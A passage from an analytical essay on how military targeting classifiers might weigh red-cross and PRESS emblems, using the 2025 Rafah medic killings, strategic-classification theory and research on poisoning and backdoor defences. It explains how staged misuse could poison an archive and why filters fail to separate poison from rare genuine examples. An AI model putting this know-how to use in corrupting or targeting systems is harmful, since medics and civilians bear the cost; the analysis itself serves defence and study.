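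Earshot and Forensic Architecture tested the claim about visibility. They built a digital model of the site and used echoes in the recordings to work out where the soldiers had stood. They concluded that the soldiers were on high ground with an unobstructed view and would have clearly seen the lights and markings. They counted at least 910 gunshots, including 844 in five and a half minutes of one video, and found that at least eight were fired from between the vehicles. They also summarise a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that the military's own reconstruction showed that the lights were visible. According to that report, the unit knew to expect more ambulances, and a soldier who didn't speak Arabic questioned a detainee about his colleagues and concluded that they were Hamas.

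If the soldiers did see the markings, they may have thought that fighters were using the ambulances, or they may have fired without caring who was inside. The published evidence doesn't show which. *‘Not the first time Hamas has abused ambulances’* (Lappin, 2025) quotes an unnamed military official making the title's claim to journalists on 5 April. This suggests that people in the military believed fighters used ambulances, but the official was defending the soldiers' conduct two weeks after the shooting and gave no evidence that the belief had influenced them.

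*‘Professional failures’ led to killing of Palestinian medics in Gaza*, by Karni, Salman and colleagues, reports how Yoav Har-Even, the general who led the inquiry, described the rule for such cases at a briefing for international media. He said that troops don't shoot at an ambulance unless they have clearly identified terrorists or someone "feels a threat" from people coming out of it. The second condition is much weaker than the legal standard, because an ambulance doesn't lose its protection when a soldier mistakes a paramedic running towards a casualty for a threat.

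Misuse explains the third shooting even less. According to the inquiry, the soldiers recognised a UN vehicle and fired at it anyway, in breach of orders, because they wanted it to leave. The military has more directly blamed a belief in misuse for the April 2024 strike on a World Central Kitchen convoy, saying soldiers thought Hamas had taken over the aid vehicles.

The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) announced a criminal investigation into the Rafah killings. The investigation may eventually establish what the soldiers saw and believed. Until it does, the case is weak evidence that past misuse makes people disregard an emblem.

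This incident is better evidence of how a false record of misuse could enter an archive. An analyst who filed it on 2 April 2025 would have recorded militants travelling in ambulances without lights. The military withdrew the claim about the lights three days later. It had first reported nine militants among the dead, and the inquiry reduced this to six. Karni and colleagues note that the inquiry neither identified the six nor provided evidence. If nobody corrected the label, a classifier could learn from a case of misuse that may never have happened. There is no sign that the Israeli army has trained software on this incident. But most of the conflicting statements came out within a month, and an archive needs some way to account for such changes.

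### How common is misuse?

In the vehicle example, 1% of marked vehicles were hostile. There seems to be no reliable figure for any real war, including those of 2025 and 2026. There are many accusations and some well-supported cases, but nobody appears to have published counts of both misuse and honest use.

Tazpit Press Service (2024) reports that a detainee named Kahlot told Israeli interrogators that Hamas in Gaza used hospitals and ambulances to hide operatives, move squad members and deliver a kidnapped Israeli soldier. His account may be true, but he gave it as a prisoner under interrogation, and it doesn't show how many ambulance trips were of this kind. The official who spoke of repeated abuse in April 2025 gave no number either.

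More than one side has used this kind of deception. The same news service reports that Israeli soldiers disguised as doctors and nurses killed three militants in a hospital in Jenin, in the West Bank. The report doesn't mention whether they wore a red cross or red crescent, so they may not have misused an emblem, and a database that counted only misuse of emblems could miss the incident. But enemies who hear about it still have a reason to distrust anyone dressed as a medic.

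The right weight for the cross depends as much on the number of honest trips as on the number of misuses. Suppose investigators prove 20 cases of misuse on the roads in the vehicle example, where 5% of unmarked vehicles are hostile. If vehicles marked with the cross made 200 trips, 10% of those trips were hostile, and the weight should be +0.75, which makes the cross a sign of danger. If they made 20,000 trips, 0.1% were hostile, and the weight should be −3.96, which makes it a strong sign of safety.

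Both counts are hard to get. A party to a war has reasons to exaggerate its enemy's misuse and conceal its own, and successful smugglers leave no record. The databases of attacks on health care don't count uneventful trips. Counts for PRESS vests are even harder to get because no treaty specifies who may wear one, so investigators would first have to decide which wearers were genuine journalists.

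Even if an army thoroughly searched randomly chosen marked vehicles, it would learn the rate of misuse only for the roads and period it covered. The searches would also delay patients.

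## Who pays when the classifier adapts?

An army that finds fighters misusing the red cross can give the cross less weight, or demand more proof that marked vehicles are harmless. Attackers then change their methods, and ambulance crews have to change theirs. *Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. Most of this research concerns loans, university admissions and spam, so its lessons for ambulances are inferences from mathematical models.

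### A game with two players

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who sees it and may alter some features before being classified. The paper's opening example is a university that favours applicants whose parents own many books, because such students tend to do well. Books are cheap, so parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

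A contestant with original features x chooses the new features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants the classifier, which sees only the altered features, to give the right answer for the original ones.

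The main result covers costs of the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Roughly, each set of features has a score, and the cost of moving to a higher-scoring set is the difference between the two scores. Jury can then get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy by accepting everyone whose features score at least s. Contestants will accept a cost of up to 2 to be classified favorably, so the rule in effect accepts those who started above s − 2. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

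Suppose an army gives vehicles points for evidence that they are harmless, and drivers can buy more points at a price of 1 each. If nobody gamed the system, the army would accept vehicles with more than 5 points. Once drivers know this, an armed truck with 3.5 points can buy enough to be accepted. The army therefore raises the threshold to 7, which is too expensive to reach for any vehicle that starts with 5 points or fewer. This restores the army's accuracy, but a genuine ambulance that starts with 5.5 points now has to buy another 1.5 to be accepted.

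A painted cross earns almost no points under this rule because it is easy to fake, even if it separated ambulances from other vehicles very well in old footage. The incentive to fake such signs also drives the compliance paradox. Features that are easy to fake also make a classifier's reliability harder to guarantee. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses a number L to measure how strongly the data shift when the classifier changes, and L is large when gaming is easy. The data needed for a given level of reliability grow by a factor of 1/(1 − L)², which is about 11 when L is 0.7. The guarantee requires L to be below 1.

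Some features are hard to fake because changing them would defeat the faker's own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of how hard features are to change was only roughly right. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing a link to malicious software makes the message much less useful. Similarly, smugglers can repaint a truck but can't leave the ammunition behind. A drone can't see ammunition under blankets, though, so the army has to search vehicles or ask their crews for some other proof.

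### The burden on genuine ambulances

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what this costs the people who deserve acceptance. They define the *social burden* of a classifier f as

B₊(f) = E[ lowest c(x, x′) for which f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

This is the average, over everyone who deserves acceptance (y = 1), of the least that each would have to spend to get it. Let U(τ) be the institution's accuracy at threshold τ after people have adapted, and let τ₀ be the best threshold when nobody adapts. Milli and colleagues proved that

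if U(τ) > U(τ₀), then B₊(τ) > B₊(τ₀)

An institution can become more accurate against gaming only by raising its threshold for acceptance. This puts some deserving people further from acceptance, so they have to do more to be accepted.

The theorem leaves open whether the extra accuracy is worth having. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold somewhere between τ₀ and the most accurate one, depending on what is at stake. One of their examples is an aid organisation that uses machine learning to allocate help after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to provide more evidence, but false claims use up supplies.

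Ambulance crews mostly lose time. In the invented archive, 990 of the 1,000 marked vehicles were harmless. If soldiers stop every marked vehicle for 20 minutes, the harmless ones lose 330 hours between them, some of it while carrying people who are bleeding. Even if the searches catch all 10 hostile vehicles, that is 33 hours of delay for each one caught.

The theorem fits this case only roughly. It assumes that raising the estimated chance of being harmless by a given amount imposes the same burden whatever the method, but painting on a cross and undergoing a roadside search might raise it equally with very different burdens. The theorem applies better to the extra proof that an army demands once it has stopped relying on the cross.

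The most important consideration is who finds that proof hard to provide. Opening the doors for soldiers delays a genuine crew by a few minutes, while smugglers who do it lose their cargo. Filing a route in advance may be no harder for smugglers in a stolen ambulance than for its rightful crew, and it is much harder for a crew answering an emergency call. A requirement like this burdens medics without stopping many attackers.

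### Crews with less to spend

Some genuine crews can supply proof more easily than others. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study two groups, A and B, where changing features costs members of B more. They count acceptance as worth 1, so nobody spends more than that. If members of A deserve acceptance when their original feature is at least τ_A, an institution can classify A perfectly with the threshold

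σ_A = c_A⁻¹(c_A(τ_A) + 1)

This is the highest value that someone who only just deserves acceptance would pay to reach. The corresponding threshold for B, σ_B, is never higher than σ_A and is usually lower. An institution that must use one threshold for everybody should choose some σ between the two, and its errors then cost

C(σ) = C_FN × p_B × P_B[τ_B ≤ x < ℓ_B(σ)] + C_FP × p_A × P_A[ℓ_A(σ) ≤ x < τ_A]

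C_FN and C_FP are the penalties for a wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance, p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population, and ℓ(σ) is the lowest starting point from which a member of the group would find it worthwhile to reach σ. The formula has only two terms because the institution makes only two kinds of error, rejecting some deserving members of B and accepting some undeserving members of A.

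For example, let A be the vehicles of a large international agency with satellite trackers and liaison officers, and let B be village ambulances. A vehicle in either group should pass if it scores at least 5 out of 10 before adding any points. An agency vehicle can add up to 4 points at an acceptable cost and a village ambulance only 2, so the correct thresholds are 9 for A and 7 for B. If the army uses 8 for both, an honest village ambulance that starts with 5.5 points can reach only 7.5 and fails. An agency truck stolen by smugglers with its tracker and papers starts with 4.5, can reach 8.5 and passes.

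Milli and colleagues give a formula for the difference in burden between groups A and B. If changing features costs B κ times as much as it costs A, and deserving members of the groups are otherwise alike, the gap is (κ − 1) × B₊,A(τ), where B₊,A(τ) is A's burden at threshold τ. When κ is 2, the gap equals A's burden, and raising the threshold can widen it but not narrow it. Groups can also differ in their starting points. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold burdened them more. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of raising a score by one point.

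Free trackers could help village ambulances, but Hu and colleagues show that subsidies can leave recipients worse off. In one of their examples, the institution starts with a threshold of 0.398, which classifies group B perfectly. It then pays 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546, because B can now afford more. Some deserving members of B fail, and those who pass spend more than before despite the subsidy. The institution is better off, but nobody in either group is. Hu and colleagues note that an institution can avoid this by keeping its threshold the same when it adds the subsidy. An army or donor handing out trackers could make the same commitment.

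Even when a classifier must accept equal shares of both groups, one group can still have to do more to be accepted, as Keswani and Celis (2022) show in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) found in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that a classifier made fair by being stricter than an ordinary one can become the less fair of the two once people adapt.

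### When the rule is secret

Armies don't publish their targeting classifiers, which seems to undermine the whole model. Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine what happens when people have to guess. If f is the real classifier and f̂ is what people believe it to be, the *price of opacity* is

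err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

or the error rate when people adapt to their guess, minus the error rate when they know the rule. A good guess can still lead to many errors. People who adapt do no more than they think necessary, so they gather just past the supposed threshold, and a slight misjudgement leaves all of them short. Some of them are people who deserve acceptance and would have got it under a published rule. The price can also be negative, in which case secrecy helps the institution.

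In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping a classifier secret could disproportionately harm people with few social connections. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) traces gaps between groups to what their members can learn from one another. A village service with two ambulances will learn very little about a drone's software, while an armed group prepared to lose vehicles can learn more by seeing which ones the army stops or hits. Retraining makes the classifier harder for everyone to learn about because, as in Xie and Zhang's model, people adapt to its previous version.

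### Free-riders and saboteurs

The attackers described so far want the classifier to accept their own vehicles. These *free-riders* benefit from trust that honest medics maintain. A *saboteur* wants the enemy to distrust the emblem, perhaps to stop medical care from reaching a town, or wants the enemy to strike real medics and disgrace itself. These motives are plausible, but there is no public evidence of anyone misusing an emblem to corrupt a classifier.

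Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) write down a similar contrast in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. In their notation, h is the classifier, y is the true label, and 1{ } equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

- A user who wants acceptance maximises 1{h(x′) = 1} − ½c(x, x′).
- An adversarial user, who wants the classifier to be wrong, maximises 1{h(x′) ≠ y} − ½c(x, x′).

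The two formulas are equivalent for the driver of an armed truck, because the wrong answer, "harmless", is the one the driver wants. Neither quite describes the saboteur, who wants the classifier to be wrong later about other people's vehicles.

A simple invented model shows how this changes the amount of misuse. Suppose an army can't tell real ambulances from false ones and lets a share 1 − m/K of marked vehicles through, where m is the number of misuses in a month and K is the number at which it stops trusting the mark altogether. Each attempt costs an attacker c, and each false ambulance that gets through is worth 1 to a free-rider. The free-rider's payoff is

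m × (1 − m/K − c)

which is highest when m = K(1 − c)/2. Beyond that point, further misuse loses more through distrust than it gains. The saboteur's payoff is 50 × m/K − c × m, so it keeps rising until no trust is left, provided that c is less than 50/K.

| Army's policy | Free-rider's best number of misuses | Genuine vehicles that then pass | Saboteur's best number of misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
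| Trust ends at 100 misuses, each costing 0.1 | 45 | 55% | 100 |
| Heavier penalties, so each costs 0.4 | 30 | 70% | 100 |
| Quicker distrust, ending at 20 misuses | 9 | 55% | 20 |

Heavier penalties reduce free-riding by a third but don't affect the saboteur, who would stop only if the penalty for each misuse exceeded 0.5. Quicker distrust reduces free-riding by four-fifths, but it makes the saboteur's job five times easier, and real ambulances get through no more often than before. The exact numbers depend on the model's linear relationships, but the two remedies would conflict without them.

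A free-rider's self-restraint is also fragile. *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) describes the ban on perfidy as supporting a minimum of trust between enemies, and no single armed group owns that trust. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) studies contestants whose gaming harms one another, such as loan applicants whose exaggerations lead a bank to tighten its rules for everyone. In the first row of the table, one group commits 45 misuses. If nine groups each pursued their own interest, they would commit 81 in total, and only 19% of genuine ambulances would get through. Their combined gain would be about a third of the single group's.

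The model also treats the cost of misuse as fixed. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) lets the cost depend on the institution's past decisions. For example, searches that recover stolen ambulances would make the next false ambulance harder to obtain.

Legal penalties may not do much to deter misuse. Soldiers who carry arms openly and wear a distinctive sign can't be prosecuted for lawful acts of war if the enemy captures them, which gives them a reason to distinguish themselves from protected people. Corn considers this incentive too weak on its own, partly because it doesn't address civil wars. A rebel who already faces prison for fighting has less to lose by painting a cross on a truck.

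Publicising misuse could shame a free-rider, but it helps a saboteur, much as true news of the CIA's sham vaccination campaign helped the Taliban discredit vaccinators. A saboteur who wants a scandal also needs the army to fire on real medics. Holding fire on marked vehicles prevents the scandal but leaves free-riders their cover. Searching vehicles works better against both, although it delays patients. Saboteurs may also lose protection for their own ambulances if the enemy stops trusting the cross, but that won't deter a group with no medics on those roads.

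### When a cost-minimising machine would strike

A distorted estimate matters only if it changes a decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule for a machine that minimises costs, which is to estimate the probability of each possibility and choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose an army counts a missed attacker as nine times as bad as a wrongful strike, and correct decisions as costing nothing. If p is the probability that a vehicle is hostile, holding fire has an expected cost of 9p and striking has an expected cost of 1 − p. The machine strikes when

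9p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.1

In the complete records, 1% of marked vehicles are hostile. The expected harm is 0.09 from holding fire and 0.99 from striking, so the machine holds fire. In the archive that kept incidents but few ordinary trips, 20% are hostile. The expected harm now appears to be 1.8 from holding fire and 0.8 from striking, so the machine strikes. If it struck all 1,000 marked vehicles, it would hit 990 harmless ones to stop 10 attackers. By the army's own weights, that does eleven times as much harm as letting them all pass.

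An ordinary check could miss the mistake. The online guide *Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns that the rule works only when scores are calibrated, so that about 20% of the cases with a score of 0.2 are hostile. This model would pass that test on its own archive, where 20% of marked vehicles are hostile, and would fail only on a fair sample of traffic from the road.

This arithmetic describes a machine that minimises its weighted errors. The legal test for attacking an ambulance is different and requires, among other things, harmful acts and an unheeded warning. The army also sets the weights, while a wrongful strike harms the people in the ambulance.

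The weights the army gives the two errors affect how easily misuse can change the decision. If it counted them equally, the machine would strike only above 50%, so an estimate of 20% would not cause a strike. Raising the estimate from 1% to 20% reverses the decision whenever the army counts a missed attacker as between 4 and 99 times as bad as a wrongful strike. With complete records, a saboteur would need to add 101 hostile marked vehicles to the original 10 to make the machine fire on marked vehicles at a weight of nine, and 981 at equal weights. The archive with only 40 harmless marked vehicles already contains 10 hostile ones, twice the 5 needed at a weight of nine.

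## Can poisoned examples be told apart from genuine rare ones?

An army that distrusts its archive could, before training, delete examples that look planted or give more weight to genuine but rare ones, such as ambulances speeding towards the front. Both repairs require telling planted examples from rare ones, which is often impossible from pictures alone. In experiments, each repair has worked against the other.

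### A trigger is a feature like any other

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of its training images. Many defences treat the altered images as outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this can't work in general, because a trigger is itself a feature, and without assumptions about the data nothing distinguishes it from the features already there.

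In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers pasted generated pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and every label was correct. A filter strict enough to delete these images would probably also delete a real photograph of a cat in a hat.

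Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the image "tennis ball", and other researchers found that antlers have a similar effect for the "deer" class in CIFAR-10.

This argument rests on examples rather than a formal proof, and some triggers are easy to find. For example, anyone who assumes that small red squares don't occur naturally in the corners of photographs can search for them. But an attacker who knows about that assumption can choose a different trigger.

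A red cross is a natural feature in this sense, and real misuse leaves nothing artificial in the picture. When smugglers drive a stolen ambulance full of ammunition past a drone, the vehicle and its markings are genuine, and the label "hostile" is correct if analysts later find out about the cargo. Saboteurs could produce identical footage by staging the same scene for the camera. The only difference is the drivers' purpose, which the camera doesn't record. Deleting the smugglers' footage could also be a mistake, because it is a true record of misuse.

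### What filters assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four families by the assumptions behind them. The last column of the table is an inference about how each assumption applies to emblems.

| Assumption | Defence | Difficulty with emblems |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples sit apart from clean ones in the network's internal representation | Delete outliers | Genuine ambulances may also sit apart |
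| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | Search for that form | Honest vehicles carry the same cross |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | Delete examples that don't fit with the rest | A correctly labelled armed truck helps the model recognise others |
| Useful genuine features appear in more examples than an attacker can change | Build a model that no small set of examples can sway | Honest ambulance trips may be a small set |

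Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on images with a certain feature when exactly k of its training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the difference that one more example makes. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave all of those images the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their defence deletes the examples that contain the strongest feature. They reason that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

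This assumption is sensible for red squares but risky for red crosses. In an archive with few marked vehicles, a standardised emblem could well be the strongest feature, and the defence would then delete genuine images of ambulances.

### Giving rare examples more weight

*Group robustness* means good accuracy on every subgroup, including rare ones. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how poisoned training data affect methods for improving group robustness. They define a group as a combination of a label and a feature that shouldn't affect the label, such as "water bird photographed on land".

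These methods use the *loss*, a number that is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability.

- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)** chooses the model whose highest average loss in any group is as low as possible. It requires someone to record the group of every training example.
- **Just Train Twice** doesn't need those records. It trains a deliberately restricted model, finds the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeat those examples many times.
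- **GEORGE** trains an ordinary model, sorts each class into clusters according to the network's internal representations, and applies group DRO to the clusters.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested Just Train Twice and GEORGE on two datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces, which the model sorts into blond and not blond. The rarest groups are water birds on land, at 1.2% of the training data, and blond men, at 0.9%. Poisoned examples made up 1% or 2% of the training data, so they were about as common as the genuine rare ones.

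The methods picked out 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples for extra weight, along with 93% to 97% of the rarest genuine group, but no more than 12.5% of the common groups. They picked out rare examples, as intended, but couldn't separate the poisoned ones from the genuine ones.

To measure the damage, the researchers repeated the training without giving the poisoned examples extra weight. In one attack, they put a white square on some images and gave them false labels. On CelebA, this attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with ordinary Just Train Twice and 0.3% of the time when the poisoned examples got no extra weight. On Waterbirds, the figures were 20.4% and 0.5%.

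Only one of the three attacks used correct labels, which makes it the closest to staged misuse of an emblem. Just Train Twice gave extra weight to every poisoned image in that attack, but the attack succeeded on only 20% of its targets, compared with 13% without the extra weight. With five targets and three runs, the difference is one image. The experiments clearly show that these methods can't separate poison from rare examples, but they don't show that the extra weight does much harm when the labels are correct.

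The amount of poison also matters. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers mislabelled members of one group and compared Just Train Twice with ordinary training.

| Poisoned share | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice | Accuracy lost in the attacked group, ordinary training | Accuracy lost in the attacked group, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
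| 0.5% | 41.1% | 83.3% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 45.0% | 77.9% | 0.1% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 46.8% |

Just Train Twice is still well worth using with 0.5% poison, because it doubles worst-group accuracy with only a modest drawback, but almost all of the benefit disappears at 2%.

### Deleting suspicious examples

Filters that delete poison can also delete genuine rare examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, which repeatedly deletes training examples that would change the model's weights in a way few other examples would. It eventually deleted nearly all the poison, but it deleted the rarest genuine group at a similar rate. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIc and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from deleting genuine rare examples. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases.

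The gap narrowed as the data grew, from 9 percentage points on a fifth of CelebA to 4 on half and 2 on the full dataset, where it was smaller than the variation between runs. Filtering may therefore do less harm to a large archive, but only if the archive has plenty of ordinary ambulance trips.

The researchers then combined the two repairs by stopping Just Train Twice from repeating examples on EPIc's list of suspects. On Waterbirds, reducing the attack's success below 1% this way lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. A perfect list of suspects would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80% with the same protection.

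The vehicle archive shows how both repairs could go wrong. Suppose a first model gets every unmarked vehicle right but misjudges 40 of the 1,000 marked ones, of which 30 are real ambulances that were speeding towards the front and ten are hostile vehicles with hidden ammunition. If Just Train Twice counts each of the 40 vehicles 20 times to help the ambulances, hostile vehicles make up 11% of the marked group instead of 1%. In the simple model, the weight on the cross then rises from −1.65 to +0.89, so the model treats the cross as a sign of danger.

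If a filter deletes the 40 vehicles instead, the archive has no hostile marked vehicles left. The weight on the cross keeps falling as long as training continues, which helps smugglers. The model also never learns that real ambulances sometimes speed towards the front.

### The impossibility theorem

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, high loss can't separate rare examples from poison. Their setting has two labels and one binary feature, which makes four groups. For each genuine group g, let p_g be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label. The attacker takes examples from the group with the highest average, p_max, and flips their labels. The probabilities of the two labels add to 1, so the model gives the flipped labels an average probability of 1 − p_max.

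The proof assumes that there is too little poison to overturn what the model learns from clean data, so that p_max > 1 − p_g for every group. Rearranging gives

1 − p_max < p_g

On average, then, the model gives the poisoned examples' labels a lower probability than those of any genuine group, however rare.

The theorem extends this to individual examples. Let μ_c and μ_p be the average probabilities for a genuine group and for the poison, and assume that the two probabilities vary independently with the same standard deviation, σ. For any ε between 0 and 1,

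if σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2, then P(the poisoned example has the higher loss) > 1 − ε

For example, if the averages are 0.55 and 0.05 and σ is at most 0.058, a poisoned example has a higher loss than a genuine one more than 90% of the time. A method that gives extra weight to every example above a certain loss will therefore include most of the poisoned examples if it includes the rare group.

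The theorem covers only flipped labels, so it doesn't apply to a correctly labelled truck with a false cross. It also doesn't rule out a method with two cut-offs, which would delete the examples with the highest loss and give extra weight to those just below. But an engineer would have to know what level of loss separates the poison from the rare examples, and the failed attempt to combine EPIc with Just Train Twice suggests that this is hard to find out.

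### A small set of verified examples

A filter can do better if someone has verified a few examples by other means. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest a reference set that contains no poison and represents every group equally, though they expect it to be difficult to collect. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a small set that includes confirmed poison. For CIFAR-10, the set had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total.

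Their filter compares every other training image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate collection. The estimated chance that an image is poisoned is

Σ e^(τ × s_j) × g_j / Σ e^(τ × s_j)

Here s_j is the image's similarity to reference image j, and g_j is 1 if that reference image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger τ gives more influence to the most similar reference images. The filter deletes any image that scores at least 0.5.

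The filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average against three attacks with correct labels and no trigger, and deleted no more than 2% of the training data. EPIc deleted about 40% of the data against one of those attacks and found fewer than 100 poisoned images. The filter did less well on a dataset with 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images.

In one comparison, the filter wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 images when its clean reference images came from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. This supports the suggestion to use a balanced set, but Han and colleagues balanced classes, not groups within a class, and didn't measure worst-group accuracy. Ambulances are a small group within the class "harmless", so an army would need to balance its set by emblem as well.

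The filter also relies on poisoned images resembling one another more than they resemble clean ones. Trucks with crudely painted crosses may meet this condition, but stolen ambulances don't, because they look most like other ambulances.

The reference set is also hard to verify. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. In the same work, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector worse than guessing. If 1% of marked vehicles are hostile, a set of 100 unsearched vehicles has a 63% chance of containing at least one hostile vehicle. Soldiers would have to search the vehicles because pictures alone aren't enough.

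### Detectors and rare classes

Some detectors fail because they rely on statistics about whole classes. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested three such detectors on handwritten digits. When the largest class was twice as large as the smallest, the detectors caught between 62% and 99% of poisoned images. When it was 200 times as large, none caught more than 0.1%.

Lin and colleagues built a detector that examines images one at a time. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's probabilities change, on the assumption that a trigger keeps them stable. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, it caught 52% to 100% of poisoned images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 3% to 25% of clean ones. If a model relies heavily on the red cross, its probabilities for genuine ambulances may be just as stable, and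 the detector could flag those images too.

A filter with a low overall false-alarm rate can also have a high rate in one group. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a filter would delete about 525 of the 10,490 harmless vehicles in the complete vehicle archive. If those were all ambulances, it could delete more than half of the 990 ambulances. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating such filters within harmless subgroups.

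Engineers can also examine the finished model. Yang and colleagues trained models to treat a hidden class as part of a known one, and built a detector for that attack that doesn't need the training data. It looks for an input that the model classifies confidently but represents internally in a way that resembles none of the known classes. With 30 clean images from each known class, it distinguished attacked models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a second dataset. Two standard backdoor detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.60. The method could expose a model that had learned to accept something quite unlike an ambulance as medical, but it might miss one that had learned to accept false ambulances, because they share most of their visible features with real ones.

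### Letting many models vote

An army could instead accept that some bad examples will get through, and limit the effect of each one. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes voting as the most popular way to get provable protection from poisoning. In a simple version, engineers use a fixed rule to divide the archive into parts, train a separate model on each part and take a majority vote. A new example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote.

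Suppose 101 models judge a vehicle, and 80 vote "harmless" and 21 "hostile". If 29 models switched sides, the vote would still be 51 to 50 for "harmless". Since each training example goes to only one model, 29 added examples could not change the result, whatever they showed. But the rule that assigns examples to models must keep all the footage of an incident together, or the 1,500 frames from a one-minute video of a single truck could reach every model.

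The drawback is that each model is trained on very few rare examples. The archive that kept incidents but few ordinary trips has 50 marked vehicles. If the rule spread them at random over 101 parts, about 60% of the models would have no red cross in their training data. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same point about real datasets in general, where many important features appear in only a few examples. They note that a leading ensemble method can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while staying accurate.

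Voting preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. If careless data collection has already led most of the models to treat the cross as a sign of danger, a few dozen examples of genuine ambulance trips may not change the vote.

Rose and Oprea's own method trains models on random samples of the data with added noise. It can certify an answer against an attacker who corrupts a limited number of training examples and makes limited changes to each one's image and label, and to the test image. The guarantee applies only if the attacker alters existing examples, so it doesn't cover staged footage inserted as new ones.

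### Detection with a guarantee

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that an effective trigger attack is always detectable in a certain statistical sense. Its test compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. For each new image, the test finds the labels that are plausible under each dataset. A label is plausible if more than a fraction ε of the dataset's examples fit their own labels no better than the image fits that label. The test flags the image if no label is plausible under both datasets.

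If two datasets are independent and the order of their examples doesn't matter, the probability of this is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. An effective attack makes it happen because the attacker's label becomes the only plausible one in the poisoned dataset but is implausible in the clean one. Against an attack on CIFAR-10 that used correct labels, the test missed 9% of poisoned items and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

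The guarantee has limited value for emblems because it requires data known to be clean. In addition, staged misuse works by adding examples that create spurious correlations, and Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an attack leaves out such examples.

Two datasets can also differ without any poisoning. If fighters begin stealing ambulances in March, the test may flag marked vehicles filmed in April. The difference would be real, but an analyst would still have to find out whether it came from a change in how the vehicles were used or only from a change to the archive.

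### Where the footage came from

An army could help that analyst by recording when and where each piece of footage was taken, which drone took it, who labelled it, and whether the drone was on a random patrol or following a tip. These records would make altered labels easier to trace and help engineers correct for selective recording. But Esfandiari and colleagues warn that standard security practices don't fully protect against insiders or people using false credentials.

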